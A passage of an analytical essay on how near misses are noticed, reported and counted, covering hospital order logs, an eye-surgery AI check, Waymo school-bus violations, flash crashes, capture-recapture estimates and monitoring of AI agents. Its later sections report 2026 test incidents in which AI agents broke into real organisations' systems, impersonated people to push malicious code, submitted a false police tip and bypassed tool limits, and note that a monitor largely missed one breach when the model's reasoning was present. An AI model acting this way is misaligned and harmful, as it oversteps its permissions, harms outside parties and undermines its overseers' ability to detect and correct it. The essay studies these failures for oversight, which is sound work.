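A safe return is therefore some evidence of safety, and a manager who then took slightly more risk would be reasoning correctly. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this doesn't explain their results, because participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The calculation also assumes an uneventful trip. If the vehicle survived only because a rock missed the wheel by a centimetre, the manager has learned something about the rocks as well, and the risk may be higher than she thought.

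The wording of a near miss can reverse its effect on how cautious people are. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur led people to underestimate the danger and skip precautions, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened led them to take more precautions. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with different amounts of real experience of these hazards.

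Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two readings "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. She believes they mainly change how people picture the consequences of an event, and have less effect on how likely people think it is. It is still an open question which reading colleagues settle on when they disagree and talk it over. This matters for reporting because a whole ward or control room often decides together whether something was worth mentioning.

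The near misses in these experiments came from managers' decisions, physical damage or the weather, not from automated systems. Tinsley and colleagues also limited their work to good outcomes that depended on chance and excluded last-minute rescues. Their findings therefore apply most directly to an automated near miss that ended well by luck, such as a wrong drug order for a patient who had already gone home. They apply less to an order that a pharmacist refused, and least to one that an interlock blocked, where "the safeguard worked" may be an accurate description.

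Still, the experiments suggest that designers of automated systems could test whether the wording of a log message changes how engineers interpret a blocked action. Engineers who read "request denied" may see the system as resilient. They may see it as vulnerable if the message states that an AI agent tried to enter the payroll system and that only one access rule stopped it, because they can then see what would have happened without the rule. But if companies worded every blocked action this dramatically, engineers would soon learn to ignore the messages.

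Hypothetical choices don't always match what people do in a real emergency. Dillon describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha threatened the state but struck North Carolina instead. The needless evacuations played only a minor part in what residents decided when Hurricane Fran approached later. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes business professor Peter Madsen's analysis of in-flight anomalies over two decades of unmanned NASA missions. Near misses were less likely to be reported in periods when NASA's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency emphasised safety over other goals and stressed the importance of the project. These are correlations, and an agency that emphasises safety may also employ more people to examine anomalies. But they suggest that managers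 can influence how many near misses their staff recognise.

### Filing: what staff leave out

At a chemical plant in the Netherlands, about 200 employees, along with contractors, filed an average of two incident reports a day, and the plant guaranteed that nobody would be punished for a report. When researchers reanalysed 50 of the reports, they found very few in which people described their own errors. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) investigated why in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*.

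In one study, 21 of the 24 operators on one of a plant's five shifts kept a confidential diary for 15 working days. Each time they recovered from an error of their own, they wrote down what had happened, what could have followed, how they had recovered, and whether they would normally have reported it. The diaries contained 33 recoveries, and the operators said they would definitely have reported three of them (9%).

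That is roughly one recovery for every ten shifts an operator worked. If three crews of 24 worked each day and all were like this one, the plant's operators would have recovered from seven or eight of their own errors a day, while the plant received only two reports a day on all subjects. The estimate is rough, but many events evidently went unreported. Operators judged that the consequences would have been as serious as those of the events people normally reported if they had not recovered.

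Two coders sorted the operators' reasons for not reporting into categories. Operators saw no lesson in the event, thought the reporting system wasn't meant for such things, had corrected the mistake themselves, or saw no remaining consequences. A few gave other reasons, such as being too busy. None mentioned fear or shame, which managers and safety staff had expected to be a major reason.

Several of these reasons concern recognising a near miss as much as reporting it. An operator who writes that a mistake "had no consequences" is judging it by its outcome, much as Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged the lucky manager. Explaining what the plant hoped to learn from good recoveries might change that operator's mind, but a guarantee against punishment wouldn't.

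The finding that operators felt no shame is uncertain, because an operator who was deeply embarrassed by an error could have left it out of the diary as well, and "I fixed it myself" is easier to write than "I was ashamed". Van der Schaaf and Kanse thought the operators had been frank with them, and the plant's record of open reporting makes that plausible. The finding should not be extended to workplaces that punish mistakes. In the research van der Schaaf and Kanse reviewed, Elwell (1995) suggested that flight crews under-report their errors because they are embarrassed or expect punishment, and that they are less likely to report an error nobody else saw. Lawton and Parker (2002) found that health professionals were more likely to report an event if it had harmed a patient, and that near misses were likely to go unreported. Suggested reasons were medical culture, blame and the threat of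 litigation.

### Would people report a machine more readily than themselves?

A nurse has no reason to be ashamed of a pump's software, so shame should suppress reports of human errors more than reports of machine errors. The Dutch study suggests that this difference is small in a workplace with a good safety culture. The operators did not report 30 of 33 recoveries, or were unsure whether they would. They gave reasons that would also apply to machine errors: they had already fixed the problem, saw no lesson in it, or saw no consequences. A nurse who corrects a pump's setting may not report it for the same reasons.

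Sharon Clarke's 1998 survey of train drivers, which van der Schaaf and Kanse call probably the most comprehensive study of its time, suggests which reasons for not reporting incidents might also apply to equipment failures. Clarke asked drivers how likely they were to report 12 imagined incidents, including equipment failures and other people's errors. Drivers who wouldn't report an incident could choose from six reasons. Only one, not wanting to get someone else into trouble, is clearly weaker when equipment is at fault. The others were that they would tell a colleague directly, that such things were part of the job, that nothing would be done, that there was too much paperwork and that managers would take no notice. A driver could give any of these reasons for not reporting a faulty display, and "nothing would be done" may be more convincing when only a supplier abroad can change the software.

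Even when a machine makes the error, shame can discourage the person who was supposed to check it from reporting the error. A doctor who catches an AI system's wrong dose looks careful when she reports it. But if she approves the dose and the patient escapes harm only because the pharmacy has run out of the drug, reporting it means admitting that she missed the error. She therefore has more reason to report the errors she catches than the ones she misses, so a hospital that relied on such reports would overestimate how well its doctors check the software.

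Someone who does report may still be blamed. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. People had noticed the discrepancies but traced them to the wrong source. Those relying on the system preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves, despite substantial evidence to the contrary. By contrast, Kahn and colleagues observe that people often blame the software after incidents with autonomous vehicles, even where a driver's inappropriate use contributed.

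If machine errors are more likely to be reported once people recognise them, that advantage has to make up for the errors people overlook earlier. The evidence is strongest for noticing, because researchers staged automation failures and knew exactly how many each person missed. The experiments on recognising near misses were also controlled, but they apply to automation only by analogy. The diary study of filing covered real work, but only on one shift at one plant, and only human errors that the operators had already noticed and corrected.

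Researchers could extend the diary method to close part of this gap. For two weeks, staff on a ward could record every error they corrected, their own or the software's, and say whether they would have reported it. To measure what staff failed to notice, the researchers would also need to plant known errors in the software's output and have a pharmacist stop any that staff missed.

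## Comparing machine records with filed reports

Computers in hospitals, cars and stock exchanges record events that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting. A log of 20 million drug orders doesn't identify the near misses, so an analyst needs a rule for finding them. The analyst can search for actions that somebody quickly reversed, or for an unusual pattern in the data. Alternatively, an organisation can run an automatic check alongside the work, or use a recorder that the system's operator doesn't control.

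### Orders that someone cancels within minutes

A doctor who orders a drug for the wrong patient often realises it almost at once, cancels the order and enters it again for the right one. She has little reason to report this, but the ordering software stores each step with a time and a name. Jason Adelman and colleagues turned this sequence into a measure called retract-and-reorder, which they tested in a 2013 trial. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more orders that a clinician places for a patient, cancels within 10 minutes, and enters for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

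In 2018, clinicians in one large US health system placed 21,401,986 orders and cancelled 385,965 of them within half an hour. Of these, 11,537 (3%, or about 32 a day) fitted the wrong-patient pattern. In another 112,114 cases, the clinician re-entered the order for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose.

A cancelled order may only mean that the doctor changed her mind. To find out, the researchers phone clinicians within six hours and ask open questions about what happened. Two other clinicians then decide separately whether the order was an error, and count doubtful cases as false alarms. They confirmed 130 of 151 events (86%) for a version of the measure that looks for drugs ordered at the wrong frequency. False alarms with such measures include switches between equivalent treatments and changes prompted by a new test result. The wrong-patient measure has also flagged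 duplicate orders that a doctor cancelled shortly before ordering the same thing for someone else.

The phone calls, made soon after each event, also showed that interruptions explained 80.6% of wrong-patient orders. Clicking on the name next to the intended one explained only 10.6%, although focus groups and surveys had suggested that this was the cause.

Because the measure finds so many events, researchers can use it to test safety rules. US national guidance had recommended that doctors open only one patient's record at a time, but a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders found no reduction in wrong-patient orders among those restricted to one record. Displaying the patient's photograph in the record looks more promising. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (2020), which covered about 2.6 million orders, found that doctors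 placed fewer wrong-patient orders when they were shown the photograph.

People caused all these near misses, and the measure deliberately excludes computer-generated orders. A hospital that wanted to study its software would have to include those orders and drop the requirement that the same person places and cancels them. The measure would then flag cases in which the software drafts an order and a doctor or pharmacist soon replaces it with a different one. Staff make these corrections all day and don't think of them as near misses.

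A program's own reversals are less informative than a person's. A doctor who cancels an order has often spotted a mistake, but trading programs cancel orders routinely. Looking for reversals also fails when the display looks normal, because nobody has a reason to cancel anything.

### A check that runs beside the work

Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan introduced an AI system to prevent mix-ups in eye surgery. A nurse uses a tablet to photograph the patient's face, the eye that staff have prepared and the artificial lens package, and the system compares each photograph with the surgical plan. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* (Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues, 2024) covers 37,529 operations, about half of them from before the system was in use.

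The system detected 30 near misses. In 26 of them, staff had prepared the wrong lens, and in four they had put the surgical drape on the wrong side. Staff had reported only nine near misses in the period before the system was introduced.

The nine near misses came from people's reports and the 30 from the system's logs, so we can't conclude that staff had been missing two-thirds of them. Staff might have corrected some of the 30 mistakes a minute later and never mentioned them. Nobody knows how many would have ended in a wrong operation, so the researchers estimated costs assuming 0%, 50% and 100% would. A fair comparison would need staff reports and system logs from the same operations.

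Actual errors rose from one to five, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Staff had not used the AI check in four of the five cases. In two of these, a surgeon implanted a wrong lens of a type that the system had not been trained to recognise. Such lenses made up 7.3% of lens operations after the system's introduction. The system's last update during the study was in January 2023, and both errors happened in March 2024. Before introducing the system, the hospital had tested it on 300 cases, half of them with deliberate errors, and it got every one right, but such a test can't include lenses that the hospital starts using later.

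In the fifth case, the check worked and kept warning that staff had prepared the wrong eye. The nurse did not manage to pass the warning on, and the surgeon injected anaesthetic into that eye. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

People made the mistakes in this study too, and the AI system was a barrier against them. A hospital could use the same arrangement to monitor a program, for example with a separate rule that compares each dose an AI agent drafts with the patient's weight. The rule should take the weight from the ward's scales, not from the agent's summary of the patient, because the summary may be the source of the error. Signallers on the Cambrian line had no such separate source.

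### Cameras on school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. Every bus in Austin's school district carries cameras to catch drivers who don't. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software flags possible violations, a contractor's staff review the video, and the district's police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a citation. The cameras also caught Waymo's driverless taxis, and nobody at the bus stop had to know that a computer was driving or file a report.

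The district had documented 19 of these violations by 24 November 2025, when the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, emailed Waymo to ask what it was doing about them (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By mid-January the count was 24. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine more in Atlanta. Waymo told CBS News that none of the events involved a collision (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The federal order on crash reporting therefore didn't apply, even though one car in Austin had stopped briefly and then driven on while a student was crossing.

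According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, NHTSA began a federal investigation based on a media report, after the Atlanta television station WXIA broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. When it opened the investigation in October 2025, NHTSA noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and called the likelihood of earlier similar incidents "high".

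Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on before it had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm. Waymo had finished installing new software on 17 November, but the cameras still recorded violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. Without these recordings, the public would have had to rely on Waymo's account of whether the repair had worked.

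In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query is not a finding that the repair failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, had a separate investigation into the Austin incidents still open in September.

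NHTSA's statement suggests that the agency knows of many incidents beyond Austin's published list. Of the 24 violations on that list, 19 had occurred by 24 November, only a week after the repair, so most of them probably happened before the repair. The unlisted incidents may have happened later in 2026 or in other cities, or Waymo may have found them in its own records.

It is unclear whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Austin's police issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo's share was about 0.3%. Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week across the country and do better than people. Neither figure shows how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus in Austin, which is needed to compare their violation rates.

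A police official instead compared Waymo's 24 citations with the record of human drivers cited in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second citation. This is unfair to Waymo in one way, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. But a citation may make a person drive more carefully, and it has no such effect on software.

### Very fast crashes and spikes in stock prices

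In a stock market, a price can collapse before any trader sees it move. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched trading data from 2006 to 2011 for such events. They counted a crash when a stock's price fell by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, moving down at least ten times without once moving up. A spike was the same pattern in reverse. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, and published their theory about them in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

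It isn't obvious that these crashes are near misses, because anyone who sold at the bottom lost money, which makes the event a small incident. They may still be near misses for a wider collapse like that of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell 900 points in less than five minutes before regaining most of the loss.

Johnson and colleagues blamed crowds of simple programs. In their model, traders react to the last *m* movements of a price, each of which is either up or down. This gives 2^(*m*+1) different strategies, shared among *N* traders, and the behaviour of the market depends on the ratio

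η = 2^(*m*+1) / *N*.

If η is well above 1, there are more strategies than traders, so few traders act alike. But programs that trade in milliseconds have to be simple, which keeps *m* small. With *m* = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so if 160 programs share them, about ten use each one and buy or sell together.

As evidence, the researchers pointed to a change at about one second, roughly the time a person needs to notice something and react. The sizes of events longer than this followed a power law, in which large events are rarer than small ones by a fixed proportion. When they included shorter events, the pattern broke down. Their model predicts this, but they acknowledged that ruling out other explanations might require data on who made each trade.

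Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed market rules instead. They examined 5,140 of the events, from four very volatile months, and concluded that "intermarket sweep orders" had started 67.85% of them. Such an order lets a trader buy or sell at one exchange immediately, even if another offers a better price, as long as the trader also sends orders for the best offers displayed elsewhere. The rules protect only the best offer at each exchange, so a large order can use up one exchange's offers at worse and worse prices while better ones remain at another. In October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were marked as sweep orders.

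Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, point to a shortage of waiting orders. They applied the same rule to 100 heavily traded stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines shares account for 444 of the 2021 events, all on one day during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against the stock rushed to buy it back. Before a typical event, the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened, a sign that few orders were waiting. When few orders are waiting, even a modest order can move the price a long way, whether a person or a program sends it.

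These explanations can all be true of the same crash if several programs react to one signal and send sweep orders into a market with few waiting orders. Studies that separate types of trader give Johnson and colleagues only limited support. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, examined shares in large and medium-sized British companies in 2014 and 2015 and found that the extreme movements appeared to come from firms that mainly trade for clients. However, these firms may use similar technology to high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders start extreme price shocks, but found that these traders make the shocks worse.

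Price data can show that something abnormal happened, but not whether a program was doing what its operators intended, so nobody can say how many of the 18,520 events were automated near misses.

### Estimating what both sources miss

An organisation that has both logs and filed reports can use the overlap between them to estimate how many near misses appear in neither. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark the fish they catch in a lake, release them, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

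Suppose that a hospital's logs contain *n*₁ = 120 near misses caused by its ordering software, that staff reported *n*₂ = 30, and that *m* = 12 events appear in both. (This *m* has nothing to do with the one in the market model.) The logs contain 12 of the 30 reported events, or 40%. If they also contain 40% of all the near misses, the total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 120 × 30 / 12 = 300.

The two sources together contain 120 + 30 − 12 = 138 different events, so 162 appear in neither.

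This calculation assumes that the logs are as good at capturing unreported events as reported ones. That is doubtful, because an obvious failure is more likely both to trigger a log entry and to catch a nurse's eye. Suppose there are really 700 near misses, 100 of them obvious and 600 obscure:

| | Number of events | In the logs | Reported by staff | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 60 (60%) | 18 (18%) | 10.8 |
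| Obscure | 600 | 60 (10%) | 12 (2%) | 1.2 |
| All | 700 | 120 | 30 | 12 |

The totals in the last row are the same as before, so the hospital would again estimate 300 near misses, less than half the true number. It would believe that 162 were missing when 562 were. Events that neither source could ever capture don't affect the estimate, so it would still be 300 even if a thousand silent failures had left no log entry and changed nothing on the screen.

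The estimate can also be too high. Staff who know that the software has logged an event may not bother to report it, which reduces the overlap. If *m* fell to 6 for this reason and the other numbers stayed the same, the estimate would double to 600. Poor matching has the same effect, because an analyst can't pair a report that lacks a time or a patient's name with the log of the same event. Chance also matters when the overlap is small, since 8 matches would give an estimate of 450 and 16 would give 225.

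Tabuchi and colleagues suggest capture–recapture as a way to allow for under-reporting. At their hospital, though, the AI system warns the nurse on the spot, so whether she reports a mistake may depend on whether the system has caught it. Hiding the warnings from staff for a trial period would give a better estimate, but no ethics committee should allow that in eye surgery. The hospital could instead have someone review a random sample of operations on video, which would include mistakes that neither source noticed. But near misses are rare. The system's logs show roughly one in every 600 operations, and at that rate a reviewer would have to watch 6,000 operations to find about ten.

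### False alarms and failures nobody expected

Analysts can reduce false alarms by making a rule stricter, but they will also miss more real events. Spector and colleagues tried different time limits for their wrong-frequency measure on about 6.2 million orders. With 30 minutes to cancel and 10 to re-enter, the measure flagged 13,186 events, and interviews suggested that 86% were errors. With limits of five and two minutes, it flagged only 5,643 events, and 90% were errors. The stricter rule would therefore find about 5,100 real errors instead of about 11,400.

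Interviews show what share of the flagged events were real near misses, but not how many near misses the measure failed to flag. A hospital might confirm 90% of its alarms and still fail to detect most of its near misses. False alarms also inflate the capture–recapture estimate. If 30 of the 120 events in the hospital's logs were not near misses, *n*₁ would be 90 and the estimate would fall from 300 to 225.

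A more basic problem is that people have to imagine a failure before they can write a rule to detect it. A stock that falls 5% in two seconds doesn't count as a crash under the 1.5-second rule, and neither does one that drops just as fast but ticks upwards once on the way. Henrichs and colleagues found that extending the limit to two seconds added less than 12% to the number of events, which suggests that the choice of time limit has a modest effect on the count. But Desagre and colleagues call the choice of method for identifying price shocks critical.

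The eye hospital's system recognised only the lenses in its training data, and the bus cameras detect only vehicles that pass a stopped bus. They would not record a Waymo car that made a different dangerous mistake a street away. Airbus could search for the Qantas fault only after investigators had learned from an accident what to look for.

An organisation can rely less on predicting how a system will fail if its rules flag the consequences of failures instead of their causes. For example, a hospital can count how often pharmacists change the orders its software drafts, without guessing how the software might go wrong. Analysts can also search AI agents' transcripts for behaviour that is harder to define in advance. With either approach, the organisation still needs to read some records that no rule has flagged.

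### When the operator holds the records

Retract-and-reorder works partly because hospitals can search their own ordering records. Austin's school district has only its own video, which shows what a car did but not why. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's findings on the 12 January violation. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

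On video, this would look like the defect Waymo had recalled its cars to fix. But if Waymo intended the car to ask for help when unsure and act on the answer, the software worked correctly and a person's mistake caused the danger. If Waymo intended the car to recognise flashing lights by itself, the near miss counts as automated. The district couldn't have told which was true from its camera footage, and a count of camera violations would mix the two kinds.

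NHTSA could in principle compare the bus cameras' list with Waymo's own records and estimate how many violations both had missed. Outsiders can't do this while the total is confidential. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep videos and detailed logs secret, since videos may identify children and passengers, and logs may reveal how the software works. But NHTSA could publish the three counts needed for capture–recapture without releasing either. Even then, outsiders would have to trust Waymo's choice of what counted as an event.

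A hospital that uses a vendor's AI agent can depend less on the vendor by keeping its own record of every order the agent sends and every change staff make to those orders. The hospital can then find quick reversals without the vendor's help. It would still need the vendor's logs to find out why the agent drafted a bad order, so the contract should guarantee access to them and state how long the vendor must keep them. If the hospital waits until after a near miss to ask, the logs may already be gone.

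## Searching the records of AI agents

The developer of an AI agent, or the organisation testing it, usually holds the fullest record of what the agent did. The software saves a transcript of each run, which contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. In 2026 several developers and testers searched these transcripts for cases where agents had strayed onto other people's systems.

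### Anthropic's searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then checked whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs in which a model was supposed to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In six runs, Claude had reached the real internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. Four of these runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

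Anthropic began looking on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had gone unread for about three months. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

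The July review also missed a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to save time, and the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. This is a good argument for letting outsiders help decide which records to search.

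Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It said in September that these included training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The company found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behaviour. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was meant to require a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". The White House said Anthropic had discovered them in late September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic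 reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

The October cases are consistent with the September result, because Anthropic considers them much less severe than the four breaches. But they show how little can be learned about near misses from that result, since a search that reports only events as bad as a known breach will leave out nearly every near miss. The July count had a similar limit. It covered only cases in which a model gained access, so the six would not have included a model that tried and failed to enter a real company's system.

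### How a two-stage search works

Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read. In the first stage, software scanned all of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude read the flagged transcripts and judged what had happened in each. At ten minutes a transcript, the second stage would have taken people about 1.5 million hours. Ten minutes is a short time to review a run like those in the four incidents, which each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

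An event has to get through three steps to be found. Its transcript has to be in the collection, the first stage has to flag it, and the second stage has to recognise it. If *c*, *a* and *b* are the chances of each, given that the event got through the step before, the share of events found is

*c* × *a* × *b*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the collection is complete (*c* = 1), the first stage flags 60% of real events, and the second recognises 90% of those. The search then finds 54% of real events. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 60%, because the first stage would still miss the other 40%. The January breach was lost in July because the collection was incomplete (*c* < 1), so improving either stage would not have found it.

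Internet access is a more useful sign for some tasks than for others. In a test meant to be sealed off, any contact with a public address is suspicious. An agent whose job is to browse the web leaves public addresses in every transcript, so the first stage flags them all and the second has to do all the filtering. If an agent deletes a colleague's files on the company's own network, the transcript may contain no public address.

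Checking how many events a first stage has missed is hard. One way is to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag, of which there were about 472 million here. If a sample of *n* transcripts contains no events, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A sample of 100,000 with no events would therefore still be compatible with about 14,000 missed events.

Another way to test a search is to see whether it finds events that are already known. Anthropic's search found all four known events, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A search with only a 47% chance of finding each one would find all four about one time in 20. The four were also an easy test, because they came from the same kind of exercise by the same partner, and Anthropic chose what to search for after it knew about them.

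The second stage can fail too. In the September assessment, Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on three of the incidents and found that it would probably have missed the most serious one. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in that case, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's own reasoning from the transcript. A dose check has the same weakness if it takes the patient's weight from the AI agent's summary.

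People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic's monitors flagged flaws in some of its training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly marked some of these flags as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a much smaller set of records. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that tested seven models on two practice networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the scope of the test.

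The most serious case was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, refused. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that some actions had a limited effect, and that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

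The maintainer's refusal was the recovery, but AISI found out through its general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed all 122 with automated scanning and expert reading. The agents had begun acting outside the test's scope on 25 July, so the problem lasted three days at most. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, but the general monitoring worked because it responded to a consequence of the agents' actions, the unusual data transfer.

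If AISI had relied on outside reports, it might have waited much longer to learn of the event. Open-source maintainers routinely reject bad contributions and have no obvious way of knowing that one came from a government laboratory's test. The reporting process would have stopped at the tracing step.

### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

In most of these cases, the public has only the developer's or tester's account. In one exception, both the tester, Trajectory Labs, and the affected organisation, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, published accounts. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents run by Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data.

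TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian summary of both sides, reports that Trajectory had told the agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch's live site on 20 October. Epoch noticed and gave the agents a way to message its staff. Within three hours, it received 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory discovered the activity separately by rereading its agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

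The two organisations moved the tests to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents got back to the real one. From 26 October, Epoch took part in further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all its tests on 2 November and acknowledged shortcomings in its procedures, including experiments it had run without consent.

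Epoch could count the requests that reached its site, but it could only guess their purpose and had not independently verified which models were involved. Trajectory named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and its transcripts recorded what its agents were trying to do. Together, the two organisations had what the capture–recapture method needs, which is two independent records of the same events. In Anthropic's July incidents, the organisations it first reached had recorded nothing, so there were no events on the second list and none on both. The formula then requires dividing zero by zero and gives no estimate.

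### Who noticed first, and how long it took

The delays vary from hours to more than half a year.

| Event (all in 2026) | Who noticed first | Time from event to discovery | Breach or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems, July | Hugging Face | At most five days | Breach |
| Anthropic's three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic | About three to four months for the earliest | Breach |
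| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Anthropic | Six to eight months | Breach |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic | 72 days | Near miss |
| Agents in AISI's tests target real people, July | A maintainer (the bad code); AISI (the wider activity) | At most three days | Near miss for the project's users |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's site, 20 October | Epoch AI | Same day | Near miss for Epoch's data |

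OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing until it told them. An outside system did react in one of the three incidents, when the automatic security of PyPI, a public registry of software, removed a malicious package within an hour of Claude publishing it. But Anthropic learned of the event from its own search, so the removal had not led anyone to the package's source.

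The false police tip shows how long each step can take. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen webpages and filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, suggesting that the sender might have seen someone relevant. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, according to the police department, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Notification took another nine days, compared with three in July. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

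The table leaves out OpenAI's 84-day delay in notifying Australia and the four months Google took to confirm a breach from May, because neither figure shows when the company first knew. The Australian case apparently involved Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists Medicare's statistics reporting service among the systems that agents accessed.

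Affected organisations seem to notice when the activity is heavy, as at Epoch, or when a person has to approve something, as with the open-source project. A single form or a quiet login leaves them much less evidence. This pattern is uncertain, because the table can't include events that neither side noticed. Organisations can search their own records once they know what to look for. After other organisations had been affected, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records and found activity by OpenAI's agents, including edits (Willison, 2026).

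### Near misses, breaches and cases in between

Anthropic's four incidents and the attack on Hugging Face were breaches, since agents entered systems that were off limits. In one case, PyPI limited the harm by removing the package, though 15 real systems had already run it. In another, the model stopped after identifying its target as real, although Anthropic's later reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

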